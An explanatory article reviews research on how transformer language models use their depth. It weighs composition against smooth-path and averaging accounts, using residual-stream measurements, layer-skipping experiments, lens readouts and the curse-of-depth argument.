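# Do deeper language models compute more, or spread the same computation over more layers?

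## Two ways a deeper model could use its extra layers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different learned numbers. A model's depth is its number of layers. GPT-3 has 96, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80. Deeper models tend to perform better, with diminishing returns.

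In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models combine intermediate results into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kind of computation over more layers. They found no sign of new kinds of computation in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, and concluded that deeper models use the added layers only to make finer adjustments. There was already some reason to suspect this, because researchers had removed up to half of the layers from trained models with little loss on knowledge tests, though performance on mathematics clearly suffered.

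### What a layer adds

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and changes that vector layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this changing vector the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

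Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens, from earlier ones to the current one. The feed-forward step, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. In the common pre-norm design, layer $l$ turns the vector $h_{l-1}$ into $h_l$ like this:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h_l = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

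Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that goes into each step, while the stream itself keeps whatever size it has reached. (The notation leaves out that the attention step also takes in the vectors of all earlier tokens at the same height.) The layer's contribution is the difference it makes to the stream, $\Delta_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$, which is the attention output plus the MLP output. After $L$ layers the stream holds

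$$h_L = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L$$

and a final output step converts $h_L$ into a probability for every possible next token.

This sum has the same form whether eighty contributions are nearly independent edits or a chain in which the fortieth depends on what the twelfth supplied. The question is therefore hard to settle by inspecting the formula.

### Why depth limits the number of dependent steps

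A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces the prediction for one next token. Within a pass, information only moves upwards. A result that appears at layer 20 is available to layer 21, for the same token and for later ones, but no token's layer 5 can use it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that information travels at most $L$ steps in a model with $L$ layers. More tokens or wider vectors let a model do more operations in parallel, but not more in sequence. A layer is a coarse unit because it contains many elementary operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that one pass of Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662 such operations deep. That depth is still finite and fixed in advance, and theorists have derived formal limits from this.

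*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Reaching the answer, Yoko Ono, takes two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Each fact is one hop. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question never names.

The second hop has to happen after the first because it uses the first hop's result. Suppose layer 10 adds a representation of Lennon to the stream at the token "Imagine". The search for Lennon's spouse can then begin at layer 11 at the earliest, either at that same token or at the final "is", once attention has copied the representation there. If the model stores its facts about marriages in layer 5, it can't use them for this search, because layer 5 ran before the representation of Lennon was available. A question about the birthplace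 of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" adds a third hop, which has to fit in the layers above the other two.

Chain of thought avoids this problem. If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", those tokens enter later passes at the first layer, so the model can use the marriage facts in layer 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in a standard transformer, information from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through written tokens. Writing a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes in sequence. Disputes about how models use depth are therefore mostly about what happens inside a single pass, where the model can't write down intermediate results.

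A correct answer does not prove that the model took both steps. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in text, so a model could have learned the pair directly. Biran and colleagues therefore discarded a question if the model also answered correctly when given a shortened version, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removes the crudest shortcuts, but probably not all of them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, expect a model to combine several ways of reaching the same prediction, from relying on words that often occur together to making a real two-hop inference.

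### Three accounts of added depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separate three ways in which layers could improve a prediction.

Under composition, a later layer uses the result of an earlier one as the input to a new step. For example, if an earlier layer produces "Lennon", a later layer can use that to find his wife, "Ono". This is the traditional picture of deep learning, in which early layers pick out simple features and later layers build abstractions from them. A deep model and a shallow one would then do similar work in, say, their first ten layers, and the deep one would use its extra layers for new steps.

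In the smooth-path account, a token's vector moves along one continuous path from its starting position to the place that gives the right prediction. Each layer covers part of the path, so a model with twice the layers takes steps half as long. Each step depends on where the last one ended, but no step starts a new kind of operation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed something close to this for earlier networks with a residual stream in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They argued that a group of successive layers refines its estimates of the same features instead of computing an entirely new representation.

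With averaging, layers depend on each other even less. Many layers, or small groups of them, each compute a rough approximation of the whole transformation, and the residual stream adds these together. Their errors differ, so they partly cancel. The idea goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016).

The smooth path and averaging are both ways of spreading computation, so there are three accounts to compare, including the one in which deeper models compute more. Most of the predictions below come from Liu and colleagues, but the column on removal is inferred from the accounts themselves.

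| Account | A layer's contribution | Removing one layer | Harder inputs | Adding layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Need not shrink in deeper models; varies with the input | Breaks every later step that needed the result | Occupy more layers, while easy inputs settle early | Brings longer chains within reach; the gain depends on how often the text calls for them |
| Smooth path | Shrinks as depth grows; neighbouring layers push in similar directions | Leaves a gap in the path, smaller in deeper models | Pass through the same even series of steps as easy ones | Makes the steps finer; the depth-related loss falls as 1/L³ once training is complete |
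| Averaging | Shrinks as depth grows; neighbouring layers push in largely unrelated directions | Takes away one estimate among many | Get the same treatment as easy ones | Cancels more error; the depth-related loss falls as 1/L |

The loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces, and its depth-related part is the part that would vanish with unlimited layers. The two exponents come from how errors add up across layers. Near the best attainable prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error in the final vector. Under averaging, each of the $L$ layers supplies $1/L$ of the total, with an error of about that size. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$, and squaring gives $1/L$. On a smooth path, each layer takes a straight step of length $1/L$ and misses the curve by only about $1/L^2$.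 These errors add up to about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$, and squaring gives $1/L^3$. Doubling the depth would therefore halve the depth-related loss under averaging and cut it to an eighth on a smooth path.

Both results assume that the layers' errors are independent. If all the layers err in the same direction, averaging does not reduce the error, and the loss for a smooth path falls as $1/L^2$. When Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a smooth path, the loss at first fell roughly as $1/L$, and the exponent approached 3 only late in training. A loss that falls as $1/L$ could therefore come from averaging or from a smooth path that the model has not finished learning.

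The two accounts are also compatible. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form functional groups, with each group doing a different job and the layers inside it averaging. In the running example, a dozen layers might jointly retrieve Lennon, and a later dozen might retrieve Ono. The model would compose between the groups and average within them, and doubling its depth would make each retrieval more reliable without adding a third hop. Such a model would also show small, similar contributions from most of its layers, which makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether deeper models compute more.

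### Reading the stream and changing it

Much of the evidence comes from two techniques. One is the logit lens, which reads a prediction from a middle layer by applying the model's final output step to $h_l$ instead of $h_L$. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers contribute nothing. If the logit lens gave nonsense at layer 5 and "Yoko" at layer 25 on the "Imagine" question, one would conclude that the answer formed somewhere in between.

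That conclusion needs some care because the logit lens is not always reliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that it gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature in different ways. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, fits a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. Curth and colleagues used the logit lens because they wanted to measure how close the stream already is to a readable answer, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the stream will become. With either lens, failing to read something does not show that it is absent. Biran and colleagues used another method to recover the bridge entity in early layers where it was not yet among the logit lens's top tokens.

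Activation patching tests what a vector in the stream contributes by replacing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run the model on one prompt and save its internal vectors, then run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, overwrite a chosen vector with the saved one, and measure how the output changes. For example, one could save the vectors from "The spouse of the performer of Born to Run is", where the bridge entity is Bruce Springsteen, and copy the layer 15 vector at the end of the song title into the "Imagine" run. If the answer shifts from Yoko Ono to Patti Scialfa, that vector carried the information that separates the two questions. Repeating this at every layer and token shows where the information is held and at which layer it moves elsewhere.

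Copying a vector from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can disagree because when researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other components made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. A mild result from removing a layer may therefore understate what the layer normally does.

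### Unused, refining and composing layers

A layer can add little and still be used, and a model can have unused layers and still compose. Removing an unused layer leaves the output unchanged. A refining layer affects the output, for example by raising the probability of "Yoko" from 60 to 80 percent when it is already the top answer. This is useful because training rewards accurate probabilities and not only the right top guess. A composing layer uses one result to find another, such as Ono from Lennon. The size of a layer's contribution can't be used to distinguish these cases, because a small vector can carry the name that everything later depends on.

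Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, offer a more direct test. Write $g_j(h)$ for the contribution that layer $j$ makes when its input is $h$. For an earlier layer $i$, they compute

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

which is the change in layer $j$'s contribution due to layer $i$ having acted first. If it is zero, the two layers merely stand in sequence and work independently. In seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, this difference for neighbouring layers averaged between 0.30 and 0.43 of the size of the later layer's contribution at the earliest checkpoint, and between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end of training. Trained layers are evidently not a pile of independent edits.

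A layer that interacts weakly with others may still be needed, as Kim and Lim stress, because it may add something large on its own. A non-zero $\delta_{ij}$ also isn't enough to show composition, in which a layer takes an intermediate answer and does something new with it. A layer that corrects the previous layer's errors will behave differently when that layer is missing, and so will a backup, but neither is composing. To show composition, one has to find the intermediate result itself, replace Lennon with Springsteen in the stream, and check that the spouse changes to match.

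## How much each layer changes the model's internal state

Before looking for intermediate results in the stream, one can ask how much each layer writes there at all. Csordás and colleagues took two measurements at every layer. The first is the relative contribution, the length of the vector that a layer adds divided by the length of the stream it adds to:

$$r_l = \frac{\|\Delta_l\|}{\|h_{l-1}\|}$$

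If the stream has length 50 and the layer adds a vector of length 5, $r_l$ is 0.1. The second is the cosine similarity between the same two vectors:

$$c_l = \frac{\Delta_l \cdot h_{l-1}}{\|\Delta_l\| \, \|h_{l-1}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Csordás and colleagues interpret a value near zero as the layer writing something new, a negative value as the layer erasing what the stream holds, and a positive value as the layer strengthening it.

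In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream's vectors at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity close to 1 almost everywhere, because a transformer's vectors tend to lie in a narrow range of directions. The layers' contributions vary much more, which is why the paper compares the stream with them instead of with itself one layer later.

In that model, which has 80 layers, the relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle, and stays low until it rises again in the last few layers. The cosine changes sign near the drop. The drop also appears in the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Because a small contribution can't change the stream's length much in one step, a sudden fall in $r_l$ can't come only from a longer stream. The layers above the middle must also add shorter vectors.

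Csordás and colleagues report that layers in the second half also contribute less in Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, but the Qwen 3 results are less uniform. Later layers kept up their relative contributions better than in Llama, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model did not fit the pattern, because all its layers made sizeable contributions and the early ones mattered less than the late ones. The cosine similarities looked much the same across the Llama and Qwen models.

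*Opportunities for Post Training Dynamic Layer Sparsity in Large Vision and Language Models* (Dotzel, 2024) had already reported small contributions from each block. The median was 5 percent in OPT-66B, an older model, and was lower in larger models.

### Why the stream grows

A pre-norm model never rescales the stream itself, so contributions accumulate. Suppose that the starting vector and every contribution have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Their squared lengths then add, by Pythagoras's theorem, so the stream entering layer $l$ has length $\sqrt{l}$. The relative contribution is therefore $r_l = 1/\sqrt{l}$, which is 0.32 at layer 10, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same average growth for independent random contributions, and notes that a layer would need an output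 about $\sqrt{L}$ long to overwrite a stream built from $L$ of them.

So the design alone should produce some decline, but the decline in the toy case doesn't match the one in Llama 3.1 70B. The toy value falls fastest at the start, from 1 to 0.16 over the first forty layers, where Llama's holds steady. Around the middle, where Llama's drops, the toy value changes by about 1 percent from one layer to the next.

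As the stream grows, later layers have to write longer vectors for their relative contribution to hold steady. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, documents this in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream lengthened by about 4.5 percent per layer, or nearly fivefold in total, and the outputs of the attention and MLP steps grew roughly in proportion. The attention weights were also larger in later layers, so at least part of the growth came from the learned weights. The pattern was common in the other models in the post, but in some the stream got shorter across some layers.

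If the stream lengthens by 4.5 percent at a layer, the vectors added there must have a combined length of at least 4.5 percent of the stream's, according to an inequality in the post. They reach that minimum only if they point exactly along the stream. A contribution at right angles to the stream would have to be about 30 percent as long as the stream to produce the same growth. The measured outputs were much shorter than that, so part of what the layers wrote must have pointed along the stream.

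The post's tentative explanation is that a layer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, so it has trouble cancelling old information exactly. Adding slightly larger new vectors that outweigh the old information is easier. Whatever the reason, exponential growth requires the layers' relative contributions to stay above a fixed minimum rather than making them shrink.

### The curse-of-depth argument

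Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that pre-norm is the root cause of weak deep layers. They track the stream's variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how spread out its coordinates are. If the coordinates average zero, the variance is the stream's squared length divided by the number of coordinates.

They assume that stream coordinates and weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. Normalisation gives every layer an input of standard size, so every layer's output has roughly the same standard deviation $s$, however long the stream has become. Treating a layer as one step instead of two, the variance after it is

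$$\sigma_l^2 = \sigma_{l-1}^2 + \rho s \, \sigma_{l-1} + s^2$$

where $\rho$ reflects how far the output is correlated with the stream. From this they conclude that the variance grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially.

The next step concerns how a small change in a layer's input affects what comes out. The change travels by two routes: unaltered along the stream, and through the layer's own computation. In matrix form,

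$$\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} = I + J_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the unaltered route, and $J_l$ describes how the layer's contribution responds. Normalisation divides the stream by $\sigma_{l-1}$ before the layer uses it, so the same nudge makes less difference when the stream is large. $J_l$ therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma_{l-1}$, and the layer comes closer to the identity map, the function that returns its input unchanged.

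Multiplying over all layers gives a limit on how strongly the final vector can respond to the first:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} \right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \left( 1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_{l-1}} + \frac{B}{\sigma_{l-1}^2} \right)$$

with $A$ and $B$ constant. If the variance grows exponentially, the extra terms shrink so fast that the product stays below a fixed number, no matter how many layers follow. Sun and colleagues infer that very deep layers do almost nothing.

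The exponential case is only the upper limit, though, and Sun and colleagues reach it by using the first layer's $\sigma$ in place of all the later, larger ones. Under the recursion itself, with a positive correlation, $\sigma$ rises by a nearly constant amount per layer, about $\rho s/2$, so the variance grows with the square of depth. The terms $A/\sigma$ then shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows without limit, and so does the product. Outputs of fixed size can't make a stream grow exponentially. GPT2-XL's stream did grow exponentially, but its layers' outputs grew as well, in which case $J_l$ need not shrink. The argument does support the weaker claim that if all layers write vectors of similar size, the influence of each additional layer declines gradually.

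The measurements in the same paper fit this weaker claim. In a 130-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps, the variance stayed fairly stable in early layers but climbed to 175 in the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, the matrices $I + J_l$ grew closer to $I$ towards the top. The most useful test compared two 130-million-parameter models that were identical except that one was pre-norm and the other post-norm, a design that rescales the stream itself after each addition. The deep layers changed the stream least in the pre-norm model, while the early layers changed it least in the post-norm model. The placement of normalisation evidently matters, but it can't be the whole cause, because Qwen 3 32B is also pre-norm and has strong late layers.

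Sun and colleagues also report angular distances, meaning the angle between the stream at two layers divided by 180 degrees. In Qwen 3 8B, nearly half of the layers were within 0.2 of the one before. This is weak evidence that those layers are inactive, because a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, and a layer could turn the stream that far by adding a perpendicular vector 73 percent as long as the stream.

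Letting contributions decline also has an advantage. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compared the size of $J_l$ with that of $I$ in stacks of feed-forward blocks, mainly before any training. Post-norm keeps the ratio constant with depth, but changes at the input then reach the output along fewer and fewer independent directions, which makes deep stacks hard to train. Pre-norm lets the ratio fall and so preserves more directions. The drawback is that most of the signal passes through only a few blocks, which moves the deep layers towards the averaging account and away from composition. On this view, pre-norm models start out with a bias against composing in their deep layers. We can't tell from measurements at initialisation how much of this bias training removes.

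### Models that differ in depth

Llama and Qwen models differ in data, width and training as well as depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. They kept the width and other settings fixed and tuned the learning rate for each model.

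Their usefulness score is the fraction of layers that are effective, meaning that they do something a simple linear map could not. For each layer, they fitted the best linear map from its inputs to its outputs, replaced the layer with that map, and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 percent. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Low-effectiveness layers | Perplexity |
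|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The variance at the last layer rose with depth and the layers' derivatives moved closer to the identity, as Sun and colleagues would predict. Muhtar and colleagues give a usefulness score of 0.75 for the 12-layer model and 0.53 for the 32-layer one. These scores do not match their own counts of effective layers, since 12 effective layers out of 12 would give a score of 1. With 20 more layers, the number of effective layers rises by six according to the counts (from 12 to 18) or by about eight according to the scores (from about 9 to 17), so the fraction of effective layers falls either way.

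The threshold is also demanding. A model with a perplexity of 13.5 has a loss of about 2.6, and raising that loss by 10 percent takes the perplexity to about 17.5. A layer whose replacement raised the perplexity to 17 would therefore count as having low effectiveness, although few developers would accept that drop in quality. If a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers, fewer of them will meet a fixed threshold even when all of them help.

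Two other scores also fell with depth. The permutation score measures how much swapping two layers changes the loss, averaged over all pairs. The causal score measures how much skipping a layer changes the contributions of later layers, but Muhtar and colleagues divide the average by the square root of the number of layers. That division alone makes the score 39 percent lower at 32 layers than at 12, so a decline in this score is hard to interpret.

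The deeper models in the table also have more parameters. In a second comparison, Muhtar and colleagues kept the total at 1.2 billion parameters and increased the number of layers from 16 to 32. Average accuracy on two question-answering tests fell by 0.5 points, and the usefulness score fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Multiplying the score by the number of layers shows that effective layers still rose from 12 to 17. Since the model did slightly worse, a higher count of effective layers evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

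Whether variance makes the layers ineffective is less clear. In the same paper, raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the variance further but also lowered usefulness, from 0.81 to 0.69. LayerNorm Scaling, Sun and colleagues' proposed remedy, divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of the layer's number. In their experiments it cut the variance and improved the loss. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers, and in *LayerRoPE* (2026) models that used it got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Variance may still play a role, but reducing it is clearly not enough to make late layers useful. The pre-norm result also suggests that deep layers do something, since adding more of them would otherwise not have helped.

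### From small to unimportant

A small contribution, even when measured correctly, can change the model's answer. Take the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and suppose the model is undecided between Yoko and Cynthia, Lennon's first wife. Suppose also that the stream has two coordinates, where the first affects all candidate answers equally and the second favours "Yoko" when positive and "Cynthia" when negative. If the stream is (100, −1) and a late layer adds (0, 3), the result is (100, 2) and the answer changes from Cynthia to Yoko. The relative contribution is only 3 percent, and the stream has turned by less than two degrees. A small contribution can also have a large effect inside the model, when a later layer's weights respond strongly to a direction in which the stream is small.

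A large contribution can also have little effect. If a layer adds an exact copy of the stream, the relative contribution and the cosine are both 1, but the next normalisation undoes the doubling, so the following layer receives the same input as it would have without the copy. The copy only halves the effect of later contributions of a given size. This is an extreme case, but the GPT2-XL measurements suggest that part of the output of real layers lengthens the stream.

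The cosine has a different weakness, because it combines everything a layer does into one number. Suppose the stream holds two features of equal strength at right angles, one for the song and one for the fact that the question asks about a spouse. If a layer replaces the song feature with one for Lennon at the same strength, it completes the first hop of the question and supplies the kind of new intermediate result that composition needs. The cosine is −0.5, which would be interpreted as erasing. If the layer instead removes the song and doubles the spouse feature, it writes nothing new, but the two effects cancel and the cosine is 0, which would be interpreted as new information. The sign change in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B therefore marks a real shift in how contributions relate to the stream, but it doesn't show that the later layers have stopped producing new features. The same caution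 applies to using the cosine to estimate a model's effective depth.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that a layer's importance depends on the task, the metric and the model. A layer's contribution could barely affect a multiple-choice score but still be needed for a calculation, and its length would be the same in both cases.

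## What skipping a layer does to later layers and later tokens

To find out what depends on a layer, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They used ten examples from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems.

They run an example through the intact model and save the residual stream after every layer. Then they run the same text again and skip layer $s$, so that layer $s+1$ receives the vector that layer $s$ would have received. The layers above work as usual on whatever reaches them. If $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is what layer $l$ contributes in the second run, the effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ is

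$$E(s, l) = \max_{\text{tokens, examples}} \frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Suppose layer 50 normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 3) when layer 12 is skipped. The difference has length 1, so the effect at that token is 1/5, or 0.2.

Csordás and colleagues use the maximum instead of the average because a late layer might matter only at the rare token that needs a long computation. A low maximum is more informative than a high one, since it means that no token in any of the examples depended much on the skipped layer, while a single odd token can produce a high maximum. They compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs in a similar way to measure the effect on the model's output.

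A variant of this experiment isolates the effect on later tokens by skipping the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position, then comparing the runs with and without the skip at the tokens after that position. Any difference there must come from the skip's effect on the earlier tokens.

### Later layers, the current token and later tokens

The two versions of the experiment give four results for the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

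| Tokens where the layer is missing | Comparison between the runs | Effect of a second-half layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | Contributions of later layers | Small |
| All | Next-token probabilities | About as large as for a first-half layer |
| Earlier ones only | Contributions of later layers at later tokens | Almost none, except for a few layers at the very top |
| Earlier ones only | Next-token probabilities at later tokens | Much smaller than for a first-half layer |

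Skipping a late layer changes the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues infer that late layers perform important computations, each adjusting the prediction largely independently of the others.

The effects on later layers are small partly because the skipped layers' own contributions are small. If a layer adds 3 percent to the stream, skipping it changes the next layer's input by about 3 percent, and most layers will respond with a change of similar size. The experiment also tests for exceptions, where a later layer reacts strongly to a small vector, and there were few in the second half. Like the relative contribution, $E$ is a ratio of lengths, so it can be small even when the answer depends on what changed.

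Skipping one layer at a time can also miss a dependence when another layer compensates. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* (González, 2025) tested a broader change by running some layers in parallel pairs, so that neither layer in a pair received the other's output. Without retraining, the models kept 95 to 99 percent of their accuracy. For the paired layers, at least, running in sequence was evidently not very important.

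Another complication is that a disturbance spreads. Skipping layer 5 changes layer 6, which changes layer 7, so a large effect on layer 50 doesn't show that layer 50 uses anything from layer 5 directly. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran a local test. They subtract layer $s$'s contribution from the input of one later layer and leave everything else as it was in the intact run. With $g_l(h)$ again standing for what layer $l$ contributes when its input is $h$, the local effect is

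$$\frac{\|g_l(h_{l-1}) - g_l(h_{l-1} - \Delta_s)\|}{\|g_l(h_{l-1})\|}$$

This test picks out pairs of layers that build on each other, and the two layers in a pair are not always close together. When the test covers only effects on later tokens, few pairs show a strong effect. Csordás and colleagues take these pairs as signs of mechanisms such as induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. In an induction head, an early layer records at each token which token came before it, and a later layer uses those records to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. This is a simple kind of composition, so the models compose at least some of the time.

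The contrast between the two halves also appears in the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter model to follow instructions made all its layers somewhat more important for later predictions, but the contrast remained. The contrast was weaker in Qwen 3. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model only started to combine information from earlier tokens around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer did most of this. The late layers still had little effect on later tokens, but useful interactions between the model's layers clearly don't end at the midpoint.

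*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same measurement to models trained on protein sequences and found a similar pattern. In the ESM2 family, late layers had relatively weak effects even at 35 million parameters, and the gap between early and late layers was clear at 150 million and above. ESM3 was a partial exception, because skipping layers in its first half also changed fairly little.

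### How much of the drop follows from the architecture

A transformer's design guarantees part of the result for later tokens. What layer $s$ writes at one token can affect a later token only through attention in a higher layer. The top layer's output goes straight to the final output step, so on a fixed text, its output at one token has no effect on later tokens, whatever the model has learned. The layer below can affect later tokens only through the top layer's attention.

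This limit tightens gradually. In an 80-layer model, layer 20 has 60 layers above it, layer 40 has 40, and layer 41 has 39. If a layer's effect on later tokens were proportional to the number of layers above it, the effect would fall by only 2.5 percent from layer 40 to layer 41, and layer 45 would still have more than half the effect of layer 20. Disturbances from early layers also have more layers in which to grow, which would make the decline steeper, but it should still be gradual, without a sudden drop in the middle. The measure is also a maximum, so it can be large even if only one higher layer relies on the output at one token. Some layers near the top do affect later tokens, even though they have few layers above them.

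So the architecture explains the zero at the top and probably some of the decline, but not a drop at the midpoint. Training is a likelier cause of that drop. Suppose a model computes something about the song title "Imagine" that later tokens will need. If layer 20 writes it, those tokens have 60 layers to use it, but if layer 60 writes it, they have only 20. Reusable results are therefore more useful when they are produced early. A prediction of the next token loses most of its value to later tokens once the real next token appears in the text, so the upper layers can do that work. The model would learn this arrangement, so other ways of training could change it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models make better use of their depth if they gain layers gradually during training.

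Earlier experiments support the idea that later tokens could use the upper layers' output but mostly don't need it. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) studied four models with six or seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they froze all the earlier tokens at some layer, so that every higher layer received the same vectors for those tokens and only the current token kept changing. On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", freezing at about the halfway point made almost no difference to accuracy. This is a stronger test than skipping one layer because it removes everything the upper half adds at earlier tokens, leaving no upper layer there to compensate for another.

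Their arithmetic experiments tested Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, on adding and subtracting single digits. Freezing the earlier tokens from layer 16 of 32 again had little effect on accuracy. Replacing their vectors with random ones was harmless only in the top tenth of the layers, and removing attention from the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. The upper layers therefore still used information from earlier tokens, but that information was already present by the middle of the model.

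The result doesn't hold on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a paragraph. There, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only if the freezing started after layer 30 of 32. The tasks with good results when freezing started at the midpoint had very short answers, and longer or harder problems may make later tokens depend on more of the upper layers' output.

### When the prediction becomes readable

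Late layers seem to serve mostly the current token. To see what they do for it, Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and compared the result with the model's final prediction. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ, and counted how many of the top five tokens were the same. The divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise at about the midpoint, where the layers' contributions shrink and their effects on later tokens fade. They conclude from this that the second half of the layers refines the predicted probabilities.

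But the same curves also show that the prediction that the logit lens decodes is still far from the final one when the second half begins. Most of the improvement happens in the layers that supposedly only refine the prediction. The first half may have already computed the answer and stored it in a form that the output step can't decode, so that the second half only has to translate it. Or the model may not have determined an answer yet. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

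Earlier work had found a similar midpoint in smaller, older models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so what a layer added seemed to matter more than its exact position.

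Lad and colleagues proposed that models work in four overlapping stages, in which they first join fragments into words and names, then build features of the text, then turn those features into candidate predictions, and finally suppress irrelevant information. The third stage begins around the model's midpoint, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common. These neurons seem to work as a group, since combining several of them predicted whether the next token would be "ing" better than any single neuron did. This fits the averaging account, at least for the stage in which the model forms its prediction.

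Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to track how predictions change across layers. They gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as common function words and punctuation, compared with about 33 percent of the final predictions. About 80 percent of the first layer's predictions of these frequent tokens changed by the end, as did nearly all its predictions of tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Overall, the models replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of their early predictions.

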